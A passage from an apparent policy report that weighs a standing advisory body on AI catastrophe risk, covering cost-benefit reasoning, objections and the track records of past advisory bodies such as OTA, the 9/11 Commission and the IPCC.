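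Mengesha and colleagues would start from what a government must be able to do. Even without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented computers, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. The researchers tried out the method by rating 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were rated indispensable, so a single gap could ruin the response. At most two people rated each capability, and the researchers put little weight on the numbers.

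They also noticed that the British government has not named anyone to work out which capabilities an AI emergency would require. This is a more concrete reason for a standing body than general political neglect, because someone would have to redo the work as the models change. The body doesn't have to be new, though, since an existing unit could adopt a better method, and the Lords committee wanted the Cabinet Office to keep producing the national assessment.

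### What would repay £100 million a year?

An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. It can show how much a body would have to achieve to justify its cost. All the inputs in this example are invented. The body costs £100 million a year, the catastrophe would kill one million people in Britain, and the government values preventing one death at £2 million. The catastrophe would then cost £2 trillion, and the body repays its budget if it lowers the yearly probability by at least

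£100 million ÷ £2 trillion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

If the catastrophe would instead kill all 70 million people in the country, the loss is £140 trillion and a reduction of about 1 in 1.4 million is enough. Whether these reductions are small depends on how large the initial risk was, so the table shows what share of the risk the body would have to remove.

| Yearly probability without the body | Share to remove if one million would die | Share to remove if 70 million would die |
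|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Impossible: removing all of it saves only £20 million a year | 7% |

The bottom row shows the problem with leaving out every risk below a fixed likelihood. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the smaller catastrophe would not justify the budget, but the larger one would cost an average of £1.4 billion a year, fourteen times the budget. Yet the assessment would leave out a risk slightly less likely than 1 in 100,000.

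Nobody can measure the inputs. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years equals an annual chance of between 1 in 285 and 1 in 135, if the risk is constant. On those figures the body would have to remove only about 0.02 per cent of the risk, or less. Someone who finds loss of control implausible might put the probability below the bottom row, and no existing data could show which of them is right.

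The body's own effect is even harder to observe. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, a country has a 90.5 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century. If the body cut that risk by a twentieth, the chance would rise to 90.9 per cent. Even after a hundred safe years, historians might not know whether the money had done any good. The body could even increase the risk, for instance by wrongly reassuring ministers about a dangerous model.

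If the loss from extinction includes everyone who would otherwise have lived in future centuries, it has no obvious upper limit, and almost any budget passes the test. That may correctly reflect how much extinction matters, but it does not help a finance ministry choose between spending £100 million and £10 billion, or between this body and another that claims to reduce the same risk.

### Is the danger too speculative?

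Some critics think the danger is too remote to deserve an office. In December 2023, Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, submitted *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. The statement compared fears of "God-like AI" with the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and argued that such language about AI polarises the debate and makes an honest discussion of the risks harder.

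The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could answer the fear about the collider with a natural experiment, which AI researchers lack. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. Omaar still thought governments should do something. Since legislators cannot know which experts are right, she suggested an institute that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence, watch for its arrival and prepare a plan for it. This is close to the forecasting and warning that a standing body would do.

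In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, another think tank, Thierer (2023) argues that people who casually call a technology existential engage in "threat inflation", which diverts attention and money and makes the public less alert to real dangers. He mainly criticises proposals for a global regulator and pauses in AI development, not a national adviser, and he recommends constant communication between governments and developers. An adviser could provide some of that communication, as well as the precise definitions that he finds missing.

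Thierer does not measure how much attention such talk diverts. The objection has limited force when it comes to money, because both kinds of worry call for much the same tests. Ministers' time is scarcer, and a prime minister who spends an afternoon on loss of control cannot spend it on AI fraud or jobs. How bad that is depends on how likely loss of control is, which nobody can measure.

### Could researchers outside government do it better?

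Universities and private institutes already study these risks, so a government could fund them instead of creating its own body. Wallsten thinks their efforts are too fragmented, with different missions and short grants. Such institutes can also close. Oxford University shut the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord had worked, in 2024, although the institute's funding had grown from about £1 million a year to several million.

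Wallsten is just as doubtful about government bodies. He argues that new ones are fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and repurposed within about eighteen months of its creation. Those that survive become hard to reform and gradually lose their independence to the politicians who control their budgets and appointments. So he wants a permanent institute outside government, with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year, and an endowment that its donors could not take back. It would be far from any capital city. It would study how companies and states behave, so it would not need access to companies' models.

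This is a good design for long-term research on strategy, but a body built this way could not tell a minister whether a particular unreleased model can help someone attack a power grid. That requires access to the model, and probably also classified knowledge about the grid. It might be sensible to put the testers in government and leave some of the theorists outside, where they can say that the government is wrong.

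### Bias, delay and capture

A body created to find danger has a reason to find it. If its staff report nothing alarming for a year, someone will ask why they need another year's money. The growth of Britain's risk lists suggests how this can happen. David Blagden, a lecturer in international security, told a UK parliamentary committee that the 2010 security assessment had 15 categories and the 2015 one 20. The public register of 2020 listed 38 risks. Blagden suspected that officials keep adding risks because they don't want to be caught out.

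Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, described a similar imbalance among regulators, who get blamed for failing to prevent a harm but not for preventing something good. An advisory body cannot block anything, so its false alarms do less harm, but its staff also have less reason to be careful. They would have more reason if they had to publish forecasts with probabilities and dates that anyone could check later.

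Officials can also err towards reassurance. Before Covid-19 they were confident that Britain was very well prepared for pandemic influenza. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told the House of Lords committee that senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions. Advisers who work near ministers every day may pick up the same confidence. The "red team" Spiegelhalter proposed, a group whose job is to attack the official assessment, would help against both biases.

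Politicians could also use the body as an excuse for delay, telling critics that they are waiting for its advice. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulation as a race between policymakers trying to learn enough to act and an industry gaining enough political power to shape the rules in its favour. Regulating therefore becomes harder the longer a government waits to learn more.

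Callander's argument is theoretical, and waiting also has benefits. Wallsten warns that premature rules can steer investment in directions that are hard to reverse. Politicians can also avoid regulating without an advisory body. President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models, and his successor revoked the order. Parliament or Congress could reduce the danger of delay by requiring the government to respond to the body's advice within a fixed time, though the government could still reject the advice.

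Of the objections, capture applies most directly to a body that tests models. If it needs a company's permission to see the next model, its staff will hesitate to publish something embarrassing about the last one. The company doesn't have to threaten them, because they know they will need to ask again in a few months. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, but then the body would no longer be purely advisory. Wallsten's institute avoids the problem by working without access to the models, so it cannot test them. Public funding means testers don't depend on the companies for their salaries, but it doesn't give them access, and it leaves them dependent on ministers who may want the companies to invest in their country.

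## How can anyone tell whether advice changed policy?

A government that follows its advisers' recommendations may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Advice can also change how a government understands a problem, even if the government rejects every recommendation. Anyone judging an advisory body has to decide which kind of influence to look for and what would count as evidence of it.

### Three kinds of influence

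Carol Weiss, who worked for years with the US government on its use of social research, argued in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway quotes this line in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* and suspects that such indirect use is far more common than the direct use people usually assume. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, though later studies often work with three.

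Advice has instrumental influence when it leads to a specific decision, law or budget. Under Landry's strict definition in *Climbing the Ladder*, the decision-makers would not have made that decision without the advice. A plausible example is the Crowe Commission, which investigated the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. It led to more money for embassy security, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of political scientist Jordan Tama's book on commissions. But the bombings were themselves a good reason to spend more, so the increase might have happened without the commission.

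Conceptual influence changes how decision-makers understand a problem without settling any specific decision. The Hart–Rudman Commission, which reported on threats to the United States in January 2001, was one of the first bodies to use the term "homeland security" in American politics. The term can lead officials to treat border control, policing and disaster response as parts of one job.

Symbolic use means citing or commissioning advice to justify a decision already made, or to postpone one. President Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that he had created commissions mainly to keep his administration's gadflies occupied, according to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

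A commission set up for political reasons can still change policy. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, says the Bush administration had deeply political reasons for setting up the Robb–Silberman Commission, which studied the intelligence failures over Iraq, but he also counts it among the commissions that sparked major intelligence reforms. A report can also influence some policymakers and not others. President Reagan already wanted the MX nuclear missile when he used a panel in 1983 to win congressional backing for it, so the advice was symbolic for him, but it may have been the reason some members of Congress voted yes.

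### Counting adopted recommendations

The simplest way to measure influence is to count how many recommendations a government adopts. Suppose a commission makes 80 recommendations and the government adopts 60. Officials had already been preparing 25 of these before the commission began work, and another 15 only asked for further study. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of all 80 |
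|---|---|---|
| Every adopted recommendation | 60 | 75% |
| Leaving out the 25 already in preparation | 35 | 44% |
| Also leaving out the 15 that only asked for further study | 20 | 25% |

The commission would prefer to advertise the first row, but even the last row does not show that the commission caused 20 changes. Ministers might have thought of the changes themselves, another adviser might have suggested them first, or a scandal might have made them unavoidable. The commissioners may also have chosen some proposals because they had heard that ministers already liked them.

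The last row can also understate the commission's influence. If the commission saved one of the 25 existing plans from a budget cut, subtracting all 25 leaves out a real achievement. The result also depends on the denominator. If the 20 rejected recommendations were all new and substantive, the commission made 40 proposals of that kind and the government adopted half of them.

Real counts have the same problems. British governments accept around 40 per cent of the recommendations of House of Commons select committees and implement a similar share, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of House of Commons select committees*. However, around 40 per cent of the recommendations ask for only a small change or for existing policy to continue. About a third of the calls for significant change succeed, a lower but more impressive rate. A committee could therefore make itself look more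 influential by asking for smaller changes.

The answer also depends on what counts as "implemented". The Cyberspace Solarium Commission made 82 recommendations on American cybersecurity in March 2020. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, hosts the commission's successor. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), published on 9 October, put the share implemented at three-quarters. Thirteen days later, FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put the share fully implemented at 35 per cent and the share nearly implemented at another 34 per cent. The higher figure presumably includes partial implementation.

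The full-implementation figure had been 48 per cent a year earlier. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status, partly because of cuts to staff and programmes and unstable leadership at the agencies responsible. FDD has an interest in showing that the commission succeeded, so its report of a decline is fairly credible. But its definition of "implemented" is generous, since it counts any recommendation for which Congress has passed a law or the president has issued an order.

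The European Union has a similar dispute over its recommendations to member states on the rule of law. According to UA.News' *Liberties says 96% of European Commission recommendations remain unimplemented*, the European Commission said that governments had fully or partly implemented 47 per cent of the recommendations it made in 2025, while the campaign group Liberties said that at least 96 per cent of the Commission's recommendations had not been fully implemented. Both figures can be right if nearly all of the 47 per cent were only partly implemented.

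Counting adopted recommendations misses conceptual influence. *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticises the underlying assumption that a decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and then applies it. The Nuffield Foundation lists seven effects of select committees beyond the adoption of their recommendations, such as drawing attention to a neglected issue and "generating fear". Presumably a department that expects awkward questions will sometimes fix a problem before anyone recommends it.

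### What made American commissions influential

In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) examined all 51 American commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked participants and responsible officials to rate its effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large), and interviewed 209 people in all. Scores ranged from 1.33, for a commission on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission, with a median of 2.95.

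Three conditions predicted more influence in Tama's statistical tests: the commission responded to a crisis, the executive branch rather than Congress created it, and it had a narrow mandate. FDD, citing Tama, says that governments adopt about half of the recommendations from commissions that follow a crisis and around 31 per cent of those from other commissions.

Tama also thinks unanimity matters, because it shows politicians that people from both parties can accept a proposal. He bases this on case studies and interviews, since unanimity was not among the three hypotheses he tested statistically. More than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous final reports, so unanimity does not guarantee success. Commissioners may also find it easier to agree where Congress is already close to agreement, in which case unanimity would accompany adoption without causing it.

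The scores deserve some caution because they rest on two to twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that the Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the following year and a half. The Aspin–Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with useful but quiet changes inside the agencies. Johnson had worked for Aspin–Brown, so he is not a neutral judge, but his complaint about the number of interviews is fair.

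Using a different standard can also reverse the verdict. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 2001 attacks, and found that the government had done little of what they proposed. She asked whether agencies had carried out the reforms, whereas Tama asked whether politicians had adopted them. He defends his choice by arguing that a commission has usually closed before implementation begins. That standard is fair for a temporary commission, but a standing body would still exist during implementation and could reasonably be judged on it.

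A more basic problem with the finding about crises is that a disaster pushes politicians to act whether or not they have appointed a commission. The gap between 31 per cent and one-half may therefore mostly reflect the effect of disasters. Every case in Tama's data had a commission, so comparing the cases can suggest which commissions did better, but not what would have happened without one. Tama's answer, based on his case studies, is that politicians know after a crisis that they must do something but disagree about what, and a credible report gives them a proposal to rally around.

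### When a regulator agrees with its experts

Research on scientific advice can draw on far more cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, then makes its own decision. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues studied 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched the votes 88 per cent of the time (*Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA*, Wonder, 2023). An earlier study of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015 found 78 per cent agreement, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but*.

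Two bodies can often agree without either affecting the other, so these figures do not by themselves show influence. Suppose the FDA and a committee each favour 80 per cent of drugs, and choose them independently. Both will favour a drug 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both will oppose it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree in 68 per cent of cases by chance. In reality they read the same trial results, which should raise agreement further.

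The FDA also has a good deal of choice over when to consult a committee. It referred 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to one, but only 6 per cent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. So the agency can have a high rate of agreement with its experts even as they play a smaller part in its decisions.

The FDA departs from its committees' advice more often when their votes are divided, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). In 2019, for instance, it approved the cancer drug Xpovio after a committee had voted 8–5 to delay. This fits Tama's view of unanimity, but unclear evidence could also explain it. Experts probably split when the evidence is hard to interpret, and in those cases the agency would be more likely to disagree with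 the majority even if it had never consulted them. A better study would record what the agency's staff intended to do before the vote and how often they changed their minds afterward.

### Tracing, citations and comparison

A researcher can look for such changes of mind by tracing a single decision through documents and interviews. This method can detect influence that arrives late or through an unexpected person. President George W. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reported in 2006. But senior officials from Barack Obama's presidential campaign told Tama that they had deliberately based his plan for ending the war on the panel's report, and Obama followed that plan in office. A count that stopped after two years would have missed this influence and made the panel look like a failure.

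Tracing is slow, and interviewees can misremember or exaggerate their own role. The Institute for Government conducted more than forty interviews to study the effect of inquiries by three British parliamentary committees. Tracing also works badly when advice is secret, which is a serious limitation for AI. If testers privately persuade a company to delay a model, outsiders may never learn of it.

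Searching debates, laws and newspapers for citations takes much less work, but attention is a poor guide to influence. The Kerner Commission's report on the American riots of 1967 sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy. The press barely covered the Hart–Rudman report when it appeared, yet Congress later created a department along the lines the report had proposed. Tama also found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so citations favour its most prominent ideas.

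The remaining method is to compare similar cases with and without an advisory body. In principle this comes closest to answering the question, but good matches are hard to find. A country with an AI safety institute may pass stricter laws than one without, but its government may have founded the institute because it was already worried about AI. Comparing the same country before and after it founded the institute avoids that problem, but AI models will also have changed in that time, and policy may have changed in response to them.

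Researchers can more easily compare two bodies that studied the same event. The 9/11 Commission and a joint inquiry by two congressional committees both investigated the attacks of September 2001, but the joint inquiry split along party lines and had far less effect. This suggests that how a body works can affect its influence, although the commission also reported later and campaigned harder.

### Four tests for a single decision

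Each method has a blind spot, so a claim that advice changed a particular decision should face four tests:

1. Did the advice come before the decision?
2. Does the decision follow the content of the advice, including any unusual details?
3. Do the people who made the decision credit the advice?
4. What else could explain the decision?

If the answer to the first question is clearly no, the advice had no instrumental influence on that decision, although politicians may still use the advice to defend the decision. A yes is only weak evidence of influence, because advisers often recommend what others have already proposed. According to Tama, most commission recommendations had already been in circulation.

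The second, more demanding test is whether a law copies specific details from a report. A law that repeats an odd threshold or a whole paragraph probably came from the report, whereas a general aim such as "better oversight" has many supporters. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission made copying easy by turning 54 of its recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Within nine months Congress had put 22 of its provisions into the annual defence act, by FDD's count. Tama's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, published by Good Authority, counts 25 recommendations. The commission's director acknowledged that some luck was involved, since the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying and left legislators looking for ready-made text.

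When decision-makers credit advisers, this is useful evidence mainly if they have nothing to gain by it. A minister may be eager to say that experts insisted on an unpopular policy, and may not mention their role in a popular one. It also matters what decision-makers are crediting. Prime Minister Burnham repeated the warning in AISI's letter of November 2026, for example, but linking the letter to anything his government did would take a separate argument.

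The Hart–Rudman Commission does well on the first three tests. It proposed a national homeland security agency eight months before the September 2001 attacks. After the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called its chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, with some 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

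The fourth test weakens the claim considerably. The Bush administration had largely ignored the report, and Lieberman became keenly interested in the proposal only after the attacks. Congress acted because of the attacks, though the commission may well be the reason it created a new department instead of giving existing agencies more money and power.

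## What did earlier advisory bodies on technology, security and climate achieve?

Earlier advisory bodies helped create government offices, laws and treaties, though usually when a disaster or an election had already made politicians want to act. Some of these gains proved easy to undo. The five bodies in the table advised on technology, terrorism, cyberattacks, climate change and pandemics, and none could order a government to do anything.

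| Body | Who created it | Size | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | US Congress | About 190 staff and $22 million a year at the end | About 750 studies and papers |
| 9/11 Commission (2002–2004) | US Congress and president | 10 commissioners, about 80 staff, $15 million in all | One report with 41 recommendations |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2018–2021, then a private successor) | US Congress | 14 commissioners | 82 recommendations in 2020 and 34 more in later papers |
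| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (since 1988) | Two UN agencies | 195 member governments, hundreds of unpaid authors, a small secretariat | Six full assessments, plus special reports |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (since 2018) | World Health Organization and World Bank | About 15 members and a small secretariat | Regular reports on pandemic preparedness |

### A think tank for Congress

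The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the nearest precedent for a government think tank on AI. Congress founded it because legislators had to vote on expensive technical programmes after hearing mainly from the people seeking the funding. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the government's experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

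Six senators and six representatives sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, half from each party regardless of which had the majority. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them early. A study could begin only if a committee chair asked for it, the board wanted it, or the director proposed it after consulting the board. Staff and outside experts reviewed the result, and the board then authorised its release, as the office explains in *The Assessment Process*. These rules made it hard for either party to use the office against the other. But only twelve of the 535 members of Congress had a direct stake in it, and critics complained that it mostly served its board.

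OTA's staff set out policy options without recommending one. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* links this caution to the structure of the legislature. An adviser to Congress serves hundreds of members who disagree, and will lose the support of many by taking sides, while a president's adviser has only one client. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) reports that one early director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the direction he took. His successor, John Gibbons, kept the office out of controversy. By 1991, researchers from two leading think tanks found that both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands.

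In February 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to give lie detector tests to many more federal employees who handled secrets, a House committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. Nine months later, OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), which found some evidence that the tests help investigate specific crimes, but very little that they work for screening employees or job applicants.

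Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. The ban eliminated 85 per cent of the tests then given, according to *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989). OTA had estimated 2 million tests in 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*, so the ban ended about 1.7 million tests a year.

Judged by the four tests for a single decision, the office's claim to have influenced this law is reasonable but incomplete. The study came first, and opponents of lie detectors quoted it while Congress was considering a ban. The law lets employers test a worker when investigating a particular loss, which fits the study's distinction between investigations and screening. However, it also lets companies screen would-be security guards and people who will handle controlled drugs, although the researchers had found little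 support for screening. It also does not protect government employees, who were the reason for the study. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had been campaigning against lie detectors for years. The study probably gave them a respectable scientific argument, while ordinary bargaining decided the details.

The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* noted that OTA reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact in Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* credits the office with large savings on government computer systems, among other things, but the foundation advocates for this kind of work.

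Many reports also arrived too late. They could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they too often came well after Congress had decided. According to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, a 1995 press article, the office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation but said his researchers would testify or write interim reports when asked.

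Caution did not always protect the office from accusations of bias either. In 1984 it published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme questioned the paper's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by Gibbons defended it. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought the staff had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed. Testers who conclude that a politically important AI model is dangerous could easily face a similar dispute.

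### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut spending. By March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, whose subcommittee funded OTA, intended to end its budget, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a newsletter article from the American Institute of Physics. Supporters of the cut said that other agencies did the same work. Representative Ron Packard, who made this argument in the House, also admitted that OTA "has done a good job".

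Bimber (1998) argues in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress picked OTA to eliminate because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. The Commerce Department's survival supports his argument. Republicans also had proposals to dismantle that department, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, but it had many businesses to defend it. OTA was also vulnerable because Congress could pass laws without its studies. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, estimates the cost of most bills before they reach a vote, so members notice if an estimate is missing.

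Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, tried to move most of its staff to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million. He failed, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. Its bipartisan board had given it supporters in both parties, but not enough to keep it open.

Part of OTA's work eventually went to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began in 2002 with a pilot study of technology for identifying people at the border, for which Congress set aside up to $500,000. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, or fewer than one a year. By AIP's count, OTA produced 51 reports in 1994 alone, though many of those were shorter papers.

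In 2019 GAO created a larger science and technology team, with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes the team as working in OTA's shadow. The team is probably safer than OTA was, because it sits inside an agency with more than 3,000 employees, whose audits Congress relies on. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, doubted that auditors would be as good as OTA at looking ahead or handling questions of values.

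Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. Michael McCord, who helped write a study that year of Congress's need for scientific advice, observed that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive the office, and wondered whether it would support a revived one for long. Moran's 2026 proposal faces the same difficulty, even if more legislators now want to understand AI.

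### A commission with a disaster behind it

The 9/11 Commission had the public attention that OTA lacked. President George W. Bush at first resisted an independent investigation of the September 2001 attacks, but the victims' families campaigned for one, and he and Congress agreed in November 2002. The commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, including its chair, Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, and its vice chair, Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman. It could summon witnesses, and its staff interviewed more than 1,200 people.

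All ten members of the 9/11 Commission signed its report in July 2004. Its best-known proposal was a Director of National Intelligence, one official to lead the country's intelligence agencies. A joint inquiry by two congressional committees had recommended the same post in December 2002, but Congress had not created it. Within five months of the commission's report, Congress passed a law creating the post.

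Both proposals followed the attacks, so the attacks alone cannot explain why only the second succeeded. The commission's unanimity and timing probably helped. The report came out less than four months before a presidential election, and Bush's opponent, John Kerry, quickly endorsed all its recommendations. This put pressure on Bush to act quickly, and in August he ordered the creation of a national counterterrorism centre, another of the commission's proposals.

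The commissioners also kept working after they published their report. When a few House Republicans held up the bill in November to protect the Pentagon's control over its own intelligence agencies, Kean, Hamilton and the victims' families lobbied for it. The commission had closed by then, but its members had raised private money for a successor, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. In December 2005 they graded the government on all 41 recommendations and gave it one A-minus, five Fs and a dozen Ds. Democrats promised in the 2006 elections to enact the remaining proposals, and after they won, Congress passed a second law in July 2007.

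To reach unanimity, the ten commissioners largely avoided blaming individual officials, which disappointed some of the families. They also failed to persuade Congress to reform its oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism, which they had called dysfunctional. The new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Few chairmen were willing to give up jurisdiction, and the total later passed 100. A proposal to put a single congressional committee in charge of AI would probably meet the same resistance.

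The post of Director of National Intelligence still exists, but with less control over budgets and staff than the commission wanted. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a restructuring that would cut the office's staff by 40 per cent, according to FDD.

### A commission that kept count

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to find a strategy against cyberattacks. It is a useful comparison because it followed costly attacks but no single disaster comparable to the September 2001 attacks. Four of its 14 commissioners were serving members of Congress, who could introduce its draft laws themselves.

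The commission's clearest success is the National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in the annual defence act for 2021. The commission had proposed the post the year before and written a separate paper on it. The idea already had supporters because the White House had abolished a weaker version of the post in 2018. According to FDD, the director's office is good at bringing agencies together but cannot enforce decisions. It can review agencies' planned cybersecurity spending, but it has no authority to align that spending across departments or settle conflicts between their rules.

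After the commission closed, its successor at FDD continued to grade its 82 original recommendations each year. FDD publishes percentages, which work out at these numbers:

| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Limited progress or serious barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
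| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

The number of implemented recommendations more than doubled in three years and then fell from 39 to 29, a decline of about a quarter. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) understated the decline as roughly 13 per cent, a figure that matches the percentage-point drop in the share of all 82 recommendations that were implemented.

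FDD's summary of its own data needs checking too. Its 2025 report puts more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including the later ones, in the top two categories, but the report's own counts for those categories are 42 and 37, a total of 79, or 68 per cent.

The reversal shows that establishing an agency in law does little to protect its budget or staff. Congress had made the country's main cyber defence agency permanent, but the Trump administration proposed to cut its budget by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook*, an opinion piece, later put the staff cut at nearly 40 per cent. The administration also closed a cyber intelligence centre and abolished the council through which companies had shared information with the government under legal protection. Many companies then shared less because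 they feared that their confidential data would become public.

Congress also disregarded some of the advice from the start. The commission wanted each house to have a single cybersecurity committee, and it wanted OTA restored. FDD reports that Congress has shown "no appetite" for combining the committees and still relies on GAO and the Congressional Research Service in OTA's place. But a law requires yearly progress reports, so the public can at least see what the government has dropped. OTA had no such duty, and the 9/11 commissioners had to pay for their progress reports with private money.

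### Science that governments sign

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research rather than doing its own. Its authors are mostly university and government scientists. Their full reports run to thousands of pages, so most politicians rely on a short summary for policymakers.

Governments approve that summary line by line. Delegates meet for a week or more with the scientists who drafted it, and the chair puts each sentence on a screen. Delegates can propose different wording, and the scientists can refuse any change that contradicts the full report. A sentence stays only once no government objects. Delegates then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

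After this process, it's hard for a government to dispute the findings, since its own delegates agreed to them. Oil exporters have signed statements that humans are warming the planet. But any government can hold out for weaker wording. In 2014, delegates removed several charts from one summary because the charts, which grouped countries' emissions by income, might have influenced negotiations over who should cut emissions most. The same information remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

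The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, gave the negotiators of the 1992 UN climate convention a common account of the science. Governments had already begun to discuss a treaty, so it is hard to say how much the assessment added. The IPCC's special report of October 2018, "Global Warming of 1.5 °C", offers stronger evidence of influence. It found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming near that level. A week later British ministers cited the report when they asked their statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether to change the national target. In June 2019 Parliament replaced the target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050 with net zero by the same year.

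This passes the first three of the four tests: the advice came before the law, the law set the same date and target, and ministers cited the advice as a reason for the law. Other influences included the Paris Agreement, which had already set a similar aim for the second half of the century, and large climate protests in London that spring.

Global emissions have followed the science much less closely. By the panel's figures, the world emitted 54 per cent more greenhouse gas in 2019 than in 1990. Growth slowed from an average of 2.1 per cent a year in the 2000s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s, and nobody knows how fast emissions would have grown without the IPCC. Even when governments agree on every sentence about the danger, they can still dispute who should pay to reduce it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target.

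The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is now preparing its seventh assessment, although President Trump ordered the United States to leave it in January 2026. A similar panel for AI could plausibly produce an agreed account of the evidence, but agreement on limits would not necessarily follow.

### The warning of September 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board gave the most accurate warning of the five bodies but had the least visible effect. The World Health Organization and the World Bank created it in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to check independently whether the world was ready for the next health emergency. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, led it with Elhadj As Sy, the head of the Red Cross federation. The board had access to important people, since its members included Anthony Fauci, the best-known infectious disease official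 in the United States, and George Gao, who ran China's disease control agency.

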